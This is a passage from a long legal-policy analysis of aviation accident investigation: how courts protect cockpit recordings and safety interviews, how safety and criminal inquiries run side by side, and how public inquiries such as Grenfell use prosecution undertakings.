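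The Lord Chief Justice added that a coroner should not reinvestigate the cause of a crash without credible evidence that the AAIB's work was "incomplete, flawed or deficient". This rule became decisive when the coroner for the Shoreham deaths asked for the cockpit film, ten expert reports from the criminal trial and transcripts of the evidence. She wanted to assess a paper by Chris Mitchell, a children's cancer specialist and friend of Hill, which suggested that Hill's head position might have reduced the blood flow to his brain.

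The High Court refused her request in February 2022. It accepted the AAIB's evidence that disclosure would harm future investigations and saw no benefit in disclosure. The AAIB had examined possible impairment in its original investigation and again in a 2019 review, and the CAA had studied the wider question separately. Mitchell had no expertise in aviation medicine or neurology.

The coroner's strongest argument was that she needed the records to find out whether there was credible evidence of a gap, but the court's rule required her to have that evidence before she could get the records. The judges accepted this because a lower threshold would let any dissenting expert reopen a specialist investigation. The rule is efficient when the investigators are right, but if a mistake is visible only in the protected material, an outsider may have no way to show it.

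The decisions about the film also show how much depends on the purpose of a request. The police obtained it in 2016, and a jury watched it in open court in 2019. During the trial, Edis refused to give a copy to the BBC and the Press Association, despite a strong presumption in favour of open justice, and in 2022 judges refused to release it to the coroner. Hill wanted the coroner to see the film, but the judges gave his consent little weight. ICAO's manual gives consent more weight, because disclosure is unlikely to do much harm if everyone the record concerns agrees.

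### Why recordings and statements differ

A cockpit recorder captures an event whether or not the crew trusts the investigators, while a witness can refuse to speak, forget a detail or answer only the exact question. The AAIB can summon a witness and require answers, but according to ICAO's manual, the witness still controls the quality and quantity of the information. Lord Jones used this difference to explain why he would release the Sumburgh recorder but might well refuse to release a witness statement.

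Controllers reportedly filed fewer reports after the Schiphol prosecution, which he treated as evidence about a system that depends on cooperation. A recorder that the law requires crews to run depends less on their cooperation.

The contrast is less sharp in practice, because a crew can erase some recordings after landing or cut the power to the recorder. The law also does not require cockpit cameras in many aircraft, so investigators benefit when owners choose to fit them. In 2022 the AAIB's Julian Firth told the High Court that he knew of cases in which disclosure had influenced crews who could alter recordings. The judges accepted his evidence and thought that releasing the Shoreham film could discourage people from fitting cameras. In 2016 the court had rejected much the same prediction about the same film.

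Courts disagree about how much proof they need that disclosure deters people. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the release of a cockpit recording for a damages claim in 2010, and noted that the first judge had received no evidence of a deterrent effect. An investigation authority that expects such requests could gather better evidence than an inspector's recollections by noting when witnesses refuse to talk or crews erase recordings, and what reasons they give.

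The British rulings also reverse the order of protection in Annex 13, which protects cockpit recordings most strongly. British judges have twice released recordings to criminal investigators while giving witness statements almost absolute protection. This makes sense if the two protections serve different purposes. Crews and their families mainly need protection from publication of a recording, and a court can give police access without publishing it. But a witness who fears prosecution is harmed by disclosure to the police, even if the statement is never published.

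### Using the published report in a civil claim

A final report is public, so standard 5.12 does not protect it. The English courts still had to decide whether such a report could be used as evidence after Orlando Rogers died in the crash of a vintage Tiger Moth in May 2011. His executors sued the pilot, Mr Hoyle, for negligence and relied on the AAIB's report. According to the law firm HFW (2014), the AAIB found that the pilot flew a loop too low to recover from the spin that followed, and that he did not have enough knowledge or training in the correct way to recover.

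In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2013), the pilot objected that the AAIB report was inadmissible opinion. Courts had used AAIB reports before, but nobody had contested their use in the cases put to the judge. The judge admitted the report, and the case summary *Hoyle v Rogers and Another* records that the Court of Appeal upheld his decision in March 2014. Lord Justice Christopher Clarke reasoned that the AAIB was independent and expert and could obtain data that others would struggle to get, if they could get it at all. He found it hard to justify withholding from a judge a report that anyone else could read. Most potential claims after air accidents also settled on the basis of such reports, which saved time and money.

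ICAO objects to this use of a report's analysis, conclusions and recommendations, but not of its facts. Investigators sometimes rely on hypotheses, which ICAO does not regard as evidence. Appendix 3 of the Annex recommends that states consider holding a separate investigation for other purposes, letting courts use only the factual parts of a report, or excluding the report altogether from cases about blame, as the United States does in damages suits. An English criminal court would not admit such a report either, which is one reason the police investigating the Shoreham crash had to repeat some of the AAIB's work.

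The law firm CMS wondered whether the decision would make witnesses less willing to come forward. The concern has some basis, because investigators may include protected material in a final report if it is relevant to their analysis, and British law no longer restricts the material once it is included. A report on the near-collision would have to explain why the marker was missing, and much of that explanation would come from the controller's interview. The flight attendant's lawyers could not obtain the interview without a court order, but they could use the published explanation to sue her employer.

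### Certainty for witnesses and justice in grave cases

A witness may have to decide within days whether to talk to investigators, while a court may not apply the balancing test until years later. She cannot know how much other evidence will survive or who will ask for her statement. ICAO's manual acknowledges that people may hesitate to cooperate if they are unsure how others could use a record, and it recommends recording decisions to make later ones more predictable. The British cases offer only limited help. Lord Jones wrote that his decision would create no precedent, Edis called one of his trial rulings "highly fact specific", and the reasons for two of the Shoreham refusals are secret.

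Absolute secrecy would assure witnesses that their evidence would stay out of court, but it could deprive a court of the best evidence in a case of serious wrongdoing. At Sumburgh, four people had died, the wreckage showed no fault, and only the recorder could provide a reliable check on what the pilots had told the police. The Lord Advocate argued that withholding such evidence damages public confidence in justice. Secrecy could also hurt an innocent pilot, because a recording can support the defence. At the Shoreham trial, the judge gave Hill's experts access to the cockpit film.

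This argument is much stronger for recordings than for statements, because nobody can recreate a lost recording, while police can question a witness themselves, with the usual legal safeguards. A state could therefore ban the use of safety interviews against the people who gave them and keep the balancing test for recordings. ICAO's manual allows this by letting a legislature do the balancing once for a whole category of record and write the result into law. Some states have protected recordings in the same way, and one of the manual's sample clauses makes on-board recordings inadmissible in most criminal cases against crew members.

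A fixed rule protecting interviews would occasionally shield someone who told investigators they had caused harm deliberately and then refused to answer the police. Legislators could make an exception for deliberate harm alone, which witnesses could understand more easily than nine factors without fixed weights. An exception for gross negligence would reassure witnesses less, because a controller cannot be sure how a court will describe her mistake.

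Without such a law, investigators have to be careful about what they promise. ICAO warns in its manual that people will trust investigators less if a court releases something the investigators had called confidential. In England, investigators could tell the controller that the police would need a High Court order to get the record of her interview, and that the court has called such an order almost inconceivable. They should also tell her that the police may question her separately, and that the published report may repeat what she says.

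## Running a safety investigation beside a criminal one

Police and safety investigators often need the same wreckage, recorders and witnesses in the same week. If the airliner had hit the van and killed its driver, detectives and AAIB inspectors would both have gone to the runway. For the next year or more, each team could have spoiled evidence that the other needed. Most conflicts between parallel investigations are predictable, so the agencies can agree how to handle many of them before an accident.

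### From the crash site to the final report

Police usually arrive first. They close the site, recover the dead and preserve anything that might prove a crime, so they tend to keep people out. Safety investigators want to get in quickly because some evidence disappears as ice melts, fuel drains away and rescuers move switches. An engineer who restarted the tower's display to resume flights could also wipe its record of whether the marker was on.

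Poor handling of wreckage harms both the safety and criminal investigations. A Jeju Air Boeing 737 crashed at Muan in South Korea in December 2024, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. A government review later found that the safety board had kept wreckage mixed with human remains in sacks outdoors. In October 2026, searchers were still finding suspected remains in wreckage stored at Gimpo airport, according to Edaily's *제주항공 참사 재수색 마무리…김포공항 보관 잔해서도 유해 추정물 발견* (2026).

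Prosecutors need a complete record of who has handled the flight recorders, and safety investigators need to get them to a laboratory. After an Airbus A320 crashed at an air show in Habsheim, France, in 1988, killing three people, aviation officials held the recorders for days before the courts took custody. The captain, whom a court later convicted, argued for years that someone had tampered with them. After search teams raised the recorders of Air France Flight 447 from the Atlantic in 2011, a judicial police officer and a court expert watched the safety investigators read them.

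Some safety tests destroy evidence that a criminal trial may need. Cutting open a valve may show why it stuck, but a defendant's expert can then never examine it intact. But if prosecutors forbid the test until a trial, other aircraft may fly for years with the same type of valve. British investigators complained of similar restrictions after the Concorde crash near Paris in July 2000. In comments attached to the French safety report, they said the French judicial authorities had kept them from examining important wreckage and taking a full part in tests.

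Interviews raise a harder conflict, because AAIB inspectors can compel the controller to answer while detectives must warn her that she may stay silent. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that prosecutors had made a businessman's trial unfair by using answers that government inspectors had compelled him to give. That ruling should keep the controller's compelled answers out of a criminal trial, but it is less clear how far it stops detectives from using them to find other evidence. Her lawyer may therefore advise her to tell the safety investigators as little as the law allows.

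Swiss rules let prosecutors use what a person told safety investigators only if that person consents. Investigators can further reduce the risk that these statements will be used in a prosecution by interviewing the person before the police do, while their memory is fresh, and storing the record where the police cannot access it.

Both teams also need experts, but few people can repair a damaged recorder or explain an airliner's flight controls, and many of them work for the manufacturer. Annex 13 lets the states where an aircraft was designed and built take part in the investigation, and they usually bring the manufacturer's engineers as advisers. If prosecutors later charge the manufacturer, its staff will have helped establish the facts of the case against it. When an expert advises both investigators and police, witnesses can't tell which inquiry they are helping. The United States limits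 the problem in damages suits by allowing NTSB employees to testify about facts they gathered but not to give opinions.

Finally, the two investigations can conflict over when to publish. Two days after a Germanwings airliner crashed in the French Alps in March 2015, the Marseille prosecutor used information from the cockpit recorder to announce that the co-pilot appeared to have crashed it deliberately. The safety investigators had not yet published anything. A prosecutor may also want a safety report delayed for fear that it will influence witnesses or jurors, but airlines need its recommendations. Investigators can publish urgent recommendations early and leave the full analysis for later, but under Annex 13 they cannot wait for a verdict.

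### Agreements made before a crash

Article 12 of Regulation 996/2010 settles several of these questions in the EU and the UK. The safety investigator in charge must keep custody of the recorders and physical evidence, and the judicial authority may send someone to accompany this evidence to the laboratory. A test that could alter or destroy evidence needs that authority's agreement, but the investigators may go ahead if it has not agreed within two weeks. Where national law lets a judge seize evidence, the investigators must still have immediate and unlimited access to it.

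The article also requires investigators, courts, police and other authorities to make advance arrangements on six subjects. The right-hand column below shows how such arrangements might deal with a fatal version of the runway collision.

| Subject in Article 12 | A possible rule |
|---|---|
| Access to the site | Police control the cordon. AAIB inspectors enter once rescue work allows, and both teams photograph objects before moving them. |
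| Preserving evidence and getting access to it | The AAIB holds the recorders and the tower display's computer. A police officer attends each examination, and both teams receive the raw data. |
| Briefings on progress | The teams speak every week about tests and timetables, but not about what witnesses said. |
| Exchange of information | Measurements go both ways. Police may give witness statements to the AAIB, but the AAIB does not give its interviews to police. |
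| Use of safety information | The controller's interview stays with the AAIB unless the High Court orders its release. |
| Resolving conflicts | A named senior inspector and a named prosecutor settle disputes within 48 hours. |

Police deliberately share witness statements with safety investigators more freely than safety investigators share theirs with police. A witness who has spoken to police under caution already expects a court to hear the account, so passing it to safety investigators does little harm. Witnesses talk to safety investigators because they expect the interview to be kept out of a criminal case, and passing it to detectives breaks that expectation.

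An agreement cannot bind a court or determine whether a prosecutor brings charges. It also works only if the officers on duty when an accident happens know it exists, so police and investigators have reason to rehearse it together.

The American rule instead gives one agency priority. Congress enacted it in 2000, after the NTSB and the FBI had clashed over the investigation of TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in July 1996, killing 230 people. FBI agents suspected a bomb or missile and took over the witness interviews. They collected more than 700 accounts, mostly as written summaries, which safety specialists could not study properly until much later. After 16 months, the FBI had found no evidence of a crime. The NTSB concluded that vapour in a fuel tank had exploded.

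Under the present rule, the FBI takes priority over the NTSB only after the attorney general has consulted the board's chair and notified the board that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident. The board may still continue its own investigation. Even gross negligence does not trigger the transfer of priority. The rule is clear and quick to apply, but it offers little guidance when prosecutors suspect carelessness and want the same evidence as the board.

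Eurocontrol tries to influence prosecutors before they face a case. With the international federations of controllers and pilots, it runs a course that introduces prosecutors to aviation and trains working pilots and controllers to advise them. A prosecutor who understands that everyone in the tower had stopped using the marker may decide that one controller's omission does not justify a charge. But the course could also make prosecutors more effective, since an adviser might point out that managers knew about the habit. To find out which effect is stronger, Eurocontrol would need to compare charging decisions in similar cases by prosecutors who had and had not taken the course.

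### Automatic criminal cases and the American exception

On 6 September 2026, an Amazon Air Boeing 767 cargo jet ran off the end of a runway at Miami, hit two vehicles and killed five people on the ground. The two pilots had minor injuries. Two days later, NTSB investigators were preparing to interview them, according to CBS News' *NTSB set to interview pilots of Amazon cargo plane that crashed* (2026). On the cockpit recording, one pilot voiced concern about the aircraft's speed while alarms sounded, but the landing continued.

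In many countries police would have opened a criminal file that day. Skores reports that analysts think charges against the Miami pilots are unlikely whatever the NTSB finds, because federal prosecutors would have to show something like gross negligence, recklessness or disregard for human life. American practice supports the analysts' view. In 2006 the crew of Comair Flight 5191 took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 people died. The first officer was the only survivor, and although the NTSB faulted both pilots, prosecutors never charged him.

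Italy's constitution requires prosecutors to act when they have evidence of an offence. French magistrates routinely investigate fatal air accidents, and Swiss law makes it an offence to endanger public transport through negligence even if nobody is hurt. Opening a case automatically has some advantages, because it does not single anyone out, families can take part, and suspects know their rights from the start. But every witness to the safety investigation knows that a criminal file exists, even when the evidence would never support a charge.

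The United States occasionally prosecutes companies after air crashes. After a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida in 1996, killing 110 people, a federal jury convicted the maintenance company SabreTech of offences involving the oxygen generators it had packed for the flight. The jury acquitted the two employees on trial, and an appeal court later threw out most of the company's convictions. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA about the aircraft's flight-control software, not with manslaughter. They settled the case without a trial, and a jury acquitted the company's former chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, of fraud in 2022.

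### What the European prosecutions produced

The table gives the time from the event to the most recent judgment. Only the Air France case is known to have unresolved appeals.

| Event | Defendants and charge | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde, near Paris, 2000; 113 dead | Continental Airlines, two of its staff and three French engineers or officials; involuntary manslaughter | A court convicted Continental and a mechanic in 2010; an appeal court cleared both of criminal liability in 2012 | 12 years |
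| Runway collision, Milan Linate, 2001; 118 dead | A controller and managers of the airport and air traffic service; negligent manslaughter | Italy's highest court upheld the convictions of the controller and several managers in 2008 | 6 years |
| Mid-air collision, Überlingen, 2002; 71 dead | Eight employees of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company; negligent homicide | A court convicted four and acquitted four in 2007 | 5 years |
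| Air France 447, Atlantic, 2009; 228 dead | Air France and Airbus; involuntary manslaughter | Acquittal in 2023, conviction on appeal in 2026 | 17 years |
| Separation incident, central Switzerland, 2013; nobody hurt | A Skyguide controller; negligent disruption of public transport | The Federal Supreme Court upheld a suspended fine in 2019 | 6 years |

Safety investigators were much faster than the criminal courts. They published their final reports about 18 months after the Concorde crash, 23 months after Überlingen and 27 months after Linate. The report on Flight 447 took 37 months, mainly because the recorders lay on the seabed for nearly two years. A trial that ends a decade later cannot be the main way to prevent the next crash, although its verdict may influence how other companies behave.

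At Linate, a small jet took the wrong taxiway in fog, entered the runway and collided with an airliner that was taking off. The airport had no working ground radar. The courts convicted the controller and the former head of the national air traffic service. On appeal, the courts cut the controller's sentence from eight years to three and cleared two airport officials.

On the night of the Überlingen collision, one controller in Zurich was handling two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had also switched off part of the warning system for maintenance. A Swiss court convicted four managers, gave three of them suspended prison sentences and fined the fourth. The controller, Peter Nielsen, never faced trial. He was killed in 2004 by a man whose wife and two children had died in the collision.

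The Swiss prosecutions over incidents are harder to defend as a response to harm. In the 2013 case, two airliners came too close to each other, but everyone on board landed safely. An appeal court also convicted Fabian Hummel, the Zurich controller, before the Federal Supreme Court cleared him. Prosecutors can reasonably argue that luck should not decide whether dangerous conduct is criminal. But safety systems depend most on reports of incidents without injury, and these incidents leave no victim whose need for justice a conviction could meet.

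The Flight 447 case depended on the link between company decisions and the pilots' actions. Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a climb and then a stall, and did not recover. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that in 2023 the court found errors of "imprudence" by Airbus and Air France but acquitted them because it found "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident.

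The 2023 court wanted to be sure that better training would have prevented the deaths, which is a much stricter standard than the one safety investigators use. Investigators can count poor training as a contributing factor because better training would have made the crash less likely.

The appeal court instead saw the pilots' actions as part of a longer chain of causes. Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that the court found Airbus had underestimated the problem with the probes and had not properly informed airlines, and that Air France had failed to train and inform its crews adequately. The court did not rule out pilot errors, but the presiding judge said of the crew that "nothing can be held against them". The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000. Prosecutors had asked for an acquittal at the first trial, then appealed against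 it.

In another French case, a Paris court convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair of involuntary manslaughter on 28 September 2026 over a crash in Mali in July 2014 that killed 116 people. It too imposed the maximum fine of €225,000, as prosecutors had requested, according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026).

### Jeju Air and Air India

A safety board can belong to a ministry that police suspect, as happened in South Korea after the Jeju Air crash. The jet landed without its wheels down and hit a concrete structure holding navigation antennas. Many experts think a more breakable structure would have saved lives. The transport ministry was responsible for the rules on such structures, and the Aviation and Railway Accident Investigation Board was part of it.

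In July 2025 the board planned to announce that birds had struck both engines and that the pilots had shut down the less damaged one. Asia News Network's *One year after Jeju Air disaster, families still wait for answers* reports that families stopped the announcement by objecting that it focused narrowly on pilot error. On 16 December police searched the board's offices. Asia Business Daily's *Police Investigate Jeju Air Disaster, Execute Search and Seizure* explains that police obtained a warrant because, without one, they could get only the internal documents the board volunteered. Police did not treat any board officials as suspects.

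A law that lets investigators refuse a request for documents gives witnesses little protection if police can then seize the same documents. Korea would need a rule specifying which records a warrant may not cover.

The board also held back the progress statement due on the first anniversary. According to Insurance Journal's *A Year On, Jeju Air Crash Report Delayed* (2025), officials wanted to wait for a law that would replace the board's members and move it to the prime minister's office. The reform was meant to make the investigation more credible, but it also caused a delay while the police continued their own investigation.

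By 11 August 2026 police had searched the transport ministry three times and placed 74 people under formal investigation, according to Seoul Shinmun's *‘12·29 여객기 참사’ 경찰 특수단, 국토부 3차 압수수색…과실치사상 등 혐의 74명 입건* (2026). Later that month the police asked prosecutors to indict seven ministry officials for falsifying official documents. 95.5 WSB's *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026) reports the allegation that the officials helped produce statements wrongly claiming that the antenna structures met the regulations. Twenty months after the crash, nobody had been to court and the board had announced no formal cause.

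In India the dispute has mostly been between the safety investigators and people asking the Supreme Court for another inquiry. Air India Flight 171 crashed at Ahmedabad seconds after take-off in June 2025. The preliminary report found that both engines' fuel switches had moved to the cut-off position, but did not establish why. An NGO, a law student and the dead captain's father asked the court to supervise an independent investigation.

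India's investigation bureau responded by citing its no-blame mandate and confidentiality rules. It told the court that an "absolute statutory prohibition" prevented it from giving cockpit recordings to any outside committee or the public, according to The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026). The bar on publication matches Annex 13, but the absolute bar on release to an outside committee comes from Indian law and does not allow for the balancing test.

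The bureau had also reviewed the voice recorder and carried out a "psychological autopsy", a study of a dead person's state of mind. Reuters' *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026) notes that the bureau's court filing did not identify whose state of mind was studied. If the final report suggests that a pilot moved the switches deliberately, readers will take it as an accusation despite the disclaimer. Both pilots are dead, so neither would be defended at a criminal trial. That gives the captain's father a reason to want a court involved, even though the investigation has no power to blame his son.

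The government proposed to give the judges the draft report in a sealed envelope in early October, according to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026). On 18 November it opposed a separate inquiry and told the court that the investigation was almost finished, according to Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026). It asked for another two to three weeks. Mehta, in *Air India AI 171 Crash*, writes that the court would wait for the report before deciding on further action.

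### The case for prosecution

Punishment might influence a company's decisions. An airline, for example, usually weighs costs over months before choosing how much to spend on training. Hudson found that criminal law does not seem to make aviation professionals more careful, but that finding concerns people doing skilled work under pressure and does not settle how a board of directors would respond.

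The French fines are too small to provide much deterrence by themselves. If a manufacturer puts the chance of a fatal crash at 1 in 100 and the chance of a conviction afterwards at 1 in 2, its expected fine is 0.01 × 0.5 × €225,000, or €1,125. Even the full fine is less than two minutes of revenue for Airbus, which took in about €69 billion in 2024. Other consequences could matter more. Fear of Landing's *The Pilots, the Probes, and the AF447 Verdict* (2026), a commentary by an aviation writer, notes that French courts can exclude convicted companies from public contracts for up to five years. For a company that sells military aircraft, even a small chance of exclusion might be worth avoiding.

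Criminal investigators can also uncover facts that safety investigators may not look for, such as what managers knew and whether they lied to a regulator. During the criminal investigation of the 737 MAX, Boeing gave the Justice Department internal messages from 2016 in which Forkner wrote that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. The FAA did not see them until months later. In the Jeju Air case, police investigated whether the ministry's public statements were accurate, a question on which a board inside the ministry could hardly be independent.

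A trial lets each side challenge the other's experts in public, which neither safety nor criminal investigators can provide alone. At the trial of the pilot in the Shoreham crash, defence evidence that he might have been impaired led the AAIB to review its findings in 2019, though it did not change them. The Flight 447 case gives less support to prosecution, because the 2012 safety report had already described the earlier probe failures and the gaps in training.

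Human rights law provides an argument that does not depend on deterrence. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights has interpreted it as requiring states to regulate dangerous activities and investigate deaths effectively. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the Court considered a methane explosion that killed 39 people at an Istanbul rubbish tip. Experts had warned the authorities of the danger two years earlier. A Turkish court gave two mayors suspended fines worth about ten euros each for neglecting their duties, but held no one responsible for the deaths.

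The Court found that this violated Article 2. If officials fully realise that a dangerous activity is likely to kill people and still fail to use their powers, the state may breach the Convention by not prosecuting them, even if families can obtain compensation. A safety investigation cannot meet that duty alone, because an effective inquiry in such a case must be capable of identifying and punishing those responsible. A state that allowed only its safety board to investigate crashes could therefore violate the Convention.

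The duty does not give families a right to a conviction or require a criminal case after every mistake. In *Calvelli and Ciglio v Italy* (2002), the Court accepted that a civil claim could satisfy the duty when a doctor had caused a death unintentionally. The controller's mistaken clearance looks more like that case. An official who read and ignored repeated warnings about a lethal structure beside a runway would be closer to *Öneryıldız*.

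### Whether the argument from candour covers companies

The argument for protecting front-line staff depends on their having information that no one else has. Companies keep much of their information in emails, test results and maintenance records, which police can seize without anyone's cooperation. A company may also have a legal duty to report defects. On this view, a state could prosecute Airbus or Air France without giving any pilot a reason to keep quiet.

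The French pilots' union SNPL joined the Flight 447 case on the victims' side and welcomed the conviction as recognition that the accident was more than a crew error. Its support suggests that pilots do not see every prosecution as a threat to themselves. But the union had an obvious interest in clearing the crew, so its support does not prove that prosecuting companies is harmless.

Fear of Landing argues that candour matters for companies too. Airbus and Air France cooperated with the investigation, which led to new rules on airspeed probes and better training without any conviction. If prosecutors can use what companies disclose to build a manslaughter case, companies may disclose less after the next crash. The commentary still supports prosecuting a company that hides information or deceives a regulator, since that would not punish disclosure.

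Though attractive, this distinction would leave a company free to ignore a known danger as long as it kept honest records. Flight 447 shows the difficulty. Investigators found 36 earlier cases of severe airspeed problems that Airbus attributed to ice in the probes. The aircraft had the same Thales model as Flight 447 in 27 of these cases and a Goodrich alternative in only two, though this comparison doesn't account for how many aircraft carried each model. According to Fear of Landing, Airbus did not mention the Goodrich probe when Air France asked about a different Thales one. Airlines had passed on the warnings as they were meant to under the safety system, and the court had to consider what the companies did with them.

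Convicting a company based on what it knew can also give companies an incentive to stay ignorant. If Airbus had collected fewer reports, prosecutors would have had less evidence that it understood the danger. Legislators can remove that incentive by making it an offence not to collect and analyse reports, or by judging companies on what a competent manufacturer would have known. Either rule would expose a careless company to at least as much legal risk as a well-informed one.

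Managers fall between the two groups. They can go to prison, unlike a company, and they may be the only ones who know why they postponed a repair or tolerated a bad habit. The candour argument therefore applies to a manager's interview with safety investigators as much as to a controller's. It does not apply to staff emails warning the manager about the marker, because police could obtain those without the interview.

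In France, since 2000, a person who indirectly causes a death is guilty of manslaughter only if they deliberately breached a safety duty or committed a serious fault that exposed others to an obvious and grave risk. A person who causes a death directly can be guilty through ordinary carelessness, and so can a company. A distant manager therefore has more protection than a pilot or controller whose mistake immediately precedes a crash. Legislators who accept that people speak more openly to safety investigators when they don't fear prosecution would want to protect the controller at least as much as the manager. They could require gross fault to convict any individual, still allow companies to be convicted for ordinary fault, and bar prosecutors from using an employee's safety interview against either the employee or the employer. If interviews could be used against the employer, an employer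 facing trial would have a strong reason to tell its staff to say as little as possible.

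## Handling public inquiries, inquests and bereaved families

Safety investigators leave names out of their reports, while criminal courts name defendants and can punish them. A British public inquiry falls between the two, because its panel questions named people in public and may criticise them harshly, but cannot convict anyone or order compensation. Bereaved families can take part, and their lawyers can propose questions for witnesses.

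### How far an inquiry can go

A minister can set up an inquiry when events have caused, or could cause, public concern. According to the explanatory notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005*, there is a strong feeling after such events that an inquiry should determine who was to blame, but an inquiry is not a court and its findings have no legal effect. Section 2 of the Act therefore bars the panel from ruling on liability, but the panel can still state facts and make recommendations that imply liability.

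Canada's accident investigation board works under a similar pair of rules but has a narrower purpose than a public inquiry. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists "who may be accountable" among the things an inquiry tries to establish. If the runway collision were fatal, an inquiry could report that managers should have changed the tower's display and had no good reason not to, while the AAIB would leave out both judgments.

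An inquiry's criticism can be severe. In September 2024 the inquiry into the fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, blamed "systematic dishonesty" by the companies that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation. A company can lose customers because of that finding even though no court has heard a charge against it.

Inquiries are also less independent of government than safety investigations. Under the *Inquiries Act 2005*, a minister writes the terms of reference, can suspend the inquiry until another investigation or a trial finishes, and can end it early. The minister must consult the chair first and give Parliament reasons, but the chair has no veto. EU law forbids anyone from giving a safety investigator such instructions.

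### Making witnesses answer

The chair can order people to give evidence on oath, write a statement or hand over documents. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is an offence, and the High Court can enforce the order. But witnesses can refuse to incriminate themselves, as they could in a civil court. So the controller would have to attend if ordered, but could refuse to say whether she knew that leaving the marker off was dangerous.

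The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, can get round this by giving an undertaking that prosecutors will not use a witness's own evidence against that witness. Answering then no longer carries that risk, so the witness can no longer refuse. The *Factsheet on the Attorney General’s undertaking to The Grenfell Tower Inquiry*, from the Attorney General's Office, lists ten earlier investigations with undertakings, including the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999.

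An undertaking is much narrower than immunity. If the controller told an inquiry that her manager had called the marker optional, prosecutors could use her answer against the manager but not against her. They could still charge her based on the radio recording, and prosecute her for perjury if she lied.

The wording of these undertakings varies between inquiries. At the Undercover Policing Inquiry (2019), the undertaking also protects a witness's spouse or civil partner, and it bars prosecutors from relying on the evidence when deciding whether to prosecute. The Grenfell factsheet says only that prosecutors will not use the evidence in a prosecution. A witness comparing the two would have reason to feel safer at the Undercover Policing Inquiry.

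Warning letters protect people from unfair criticism but not from prosecution. Under the Inquiry Rules 2006, an inquiry report may not contain explicit or significant criticism of anyone unless the chair has first sent that person a letter and allowed a reasonable time to reply. The letter sets out the proposed criticism and the evidence for it. People can then correct mistakes, but the process delays the report. Because the letters are confidential, families cannot see whether the inquiry softened a criticism after the criticised person's lawyers replied.

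### Grenfell: the inquiry reports before anyone is charged

The Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people on 14 June 2017. Contractors had covered the tower in flammable cladding during a refurbishment between 2012 and 2016. Britain had no independent body that investigated building fires purely for safety, as the AAIB does for air accidents, so the inquiry had to do that work as well as hold people to account.

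In early 2020, just before witnesses from the Grenfell Tower refurbishment were due to give evidence, several of them asked for an undertaking, including the architects, the cladding contractor and the organisation that managed the tower. According to Construction Management, their barrister indicated that without one they would probably refuse to answer any question about the design, materials or building work. AOL's *Grenfell Tower chairman advised to grant firms’ immunity request* (2020) reports that the inquiry's own lawyer supported the request because silence from key witnesses would "frustrate the exercise of public investigation".

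The chair, the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick, agreed, and expected that witnesses who did answer would otherwise be "considerably less candid". The Attorney General, Suella Braverman, gave the undertaking to individuals that February. On 1 June, the Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General extends undertaking for Grenfell Tower Inquiry* (2020) that the undertaking would also cover companies. Both versions protected only spoken evidence, so prosecutors could still use every email, contract and written statement.

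The extension gave employers less reason to keep their staff quiet, but no British undertaking can bind a foreign court. Three witnesses connected with the French branch of Arconic, which made the cladding panels, did not attend, citing a French law that restricts giving evidence in foreign proceedings.

| Date | Inquiry | Police and prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | The government announces an inquiry | The Metropolitan Police open a criminal investigation |
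| October 2019 | The first report identifies the cladding as the main reason the fire spread | The investigation continues |
| February to June 2020 | Witnesses and then companies receive undertakings | Police do not suggest that the first undertaking would hamper them |
| September 2024 | The final report appears | Detectives begin checking the report against their evidence |
| September 2026 | | Police announce that prosecutors have their files |
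| By 14 June 2027 | | Prosecutors have promised charging decisions |

In late 2026 nobody had yet been charged with causing the Grenfell fire. Police announced on 30 September that they had asked prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges, according to Reuters' *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026). The files they passed to prosecutors concern 54 people and 20 organisations, including the housing ministry and the local council, according to Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026). Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people* lists the possible offences as corporate and gross negligence manslaughter, fraud, health and safety offences, and misconduct in public office.

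Because the inquiry went first, families had a full explanation two years before prosecutors had the files. If ministers had suspended it until after any trials, its recommendations might not have appeared until the 2030s. But even at a trial in 2028, lawyers would be questioning witnesses about decisions they made 12 to 16 years earlier.

The delay probably has other causes besides the inquiry. Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* quotes lawyers who point to the number of potential defendants and the complex chains of responsibility. The Flight 447 case, which had no public inquiry, took 17 years to reach a conviction.

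### Whether an undertaking harms a prosecution

Lawyers disagreed about how the Grenfell undertaking would affect future trials. *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week two*, by Apps in the housing magazine Inside Housing, sets out the arguments. An undertaking could help prosecutors because witnesses have to reveal their explanations, which shows whether they have a defence that would destroy the case. It could also hurt prosecutors, because a defence barrister may argue that they are relying on knowledge from the protected answers, even if they never quote them. One experienced criminal barrister told the magazine that defendants would certainly try this.

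In 1987 the US Congress gave Oliver North, a former White House aide, immunity for his televised testimony about secret arms sales to Iran. An appeal court later set aside his convictions because the testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. In such cases, American prosecutors must prove that their evidence came from an independent source, which is a stricter condition than the Grenfell undertaking sets. British police can still protect a case by recording what they know, and how they learned it, before a protected witness speaks.

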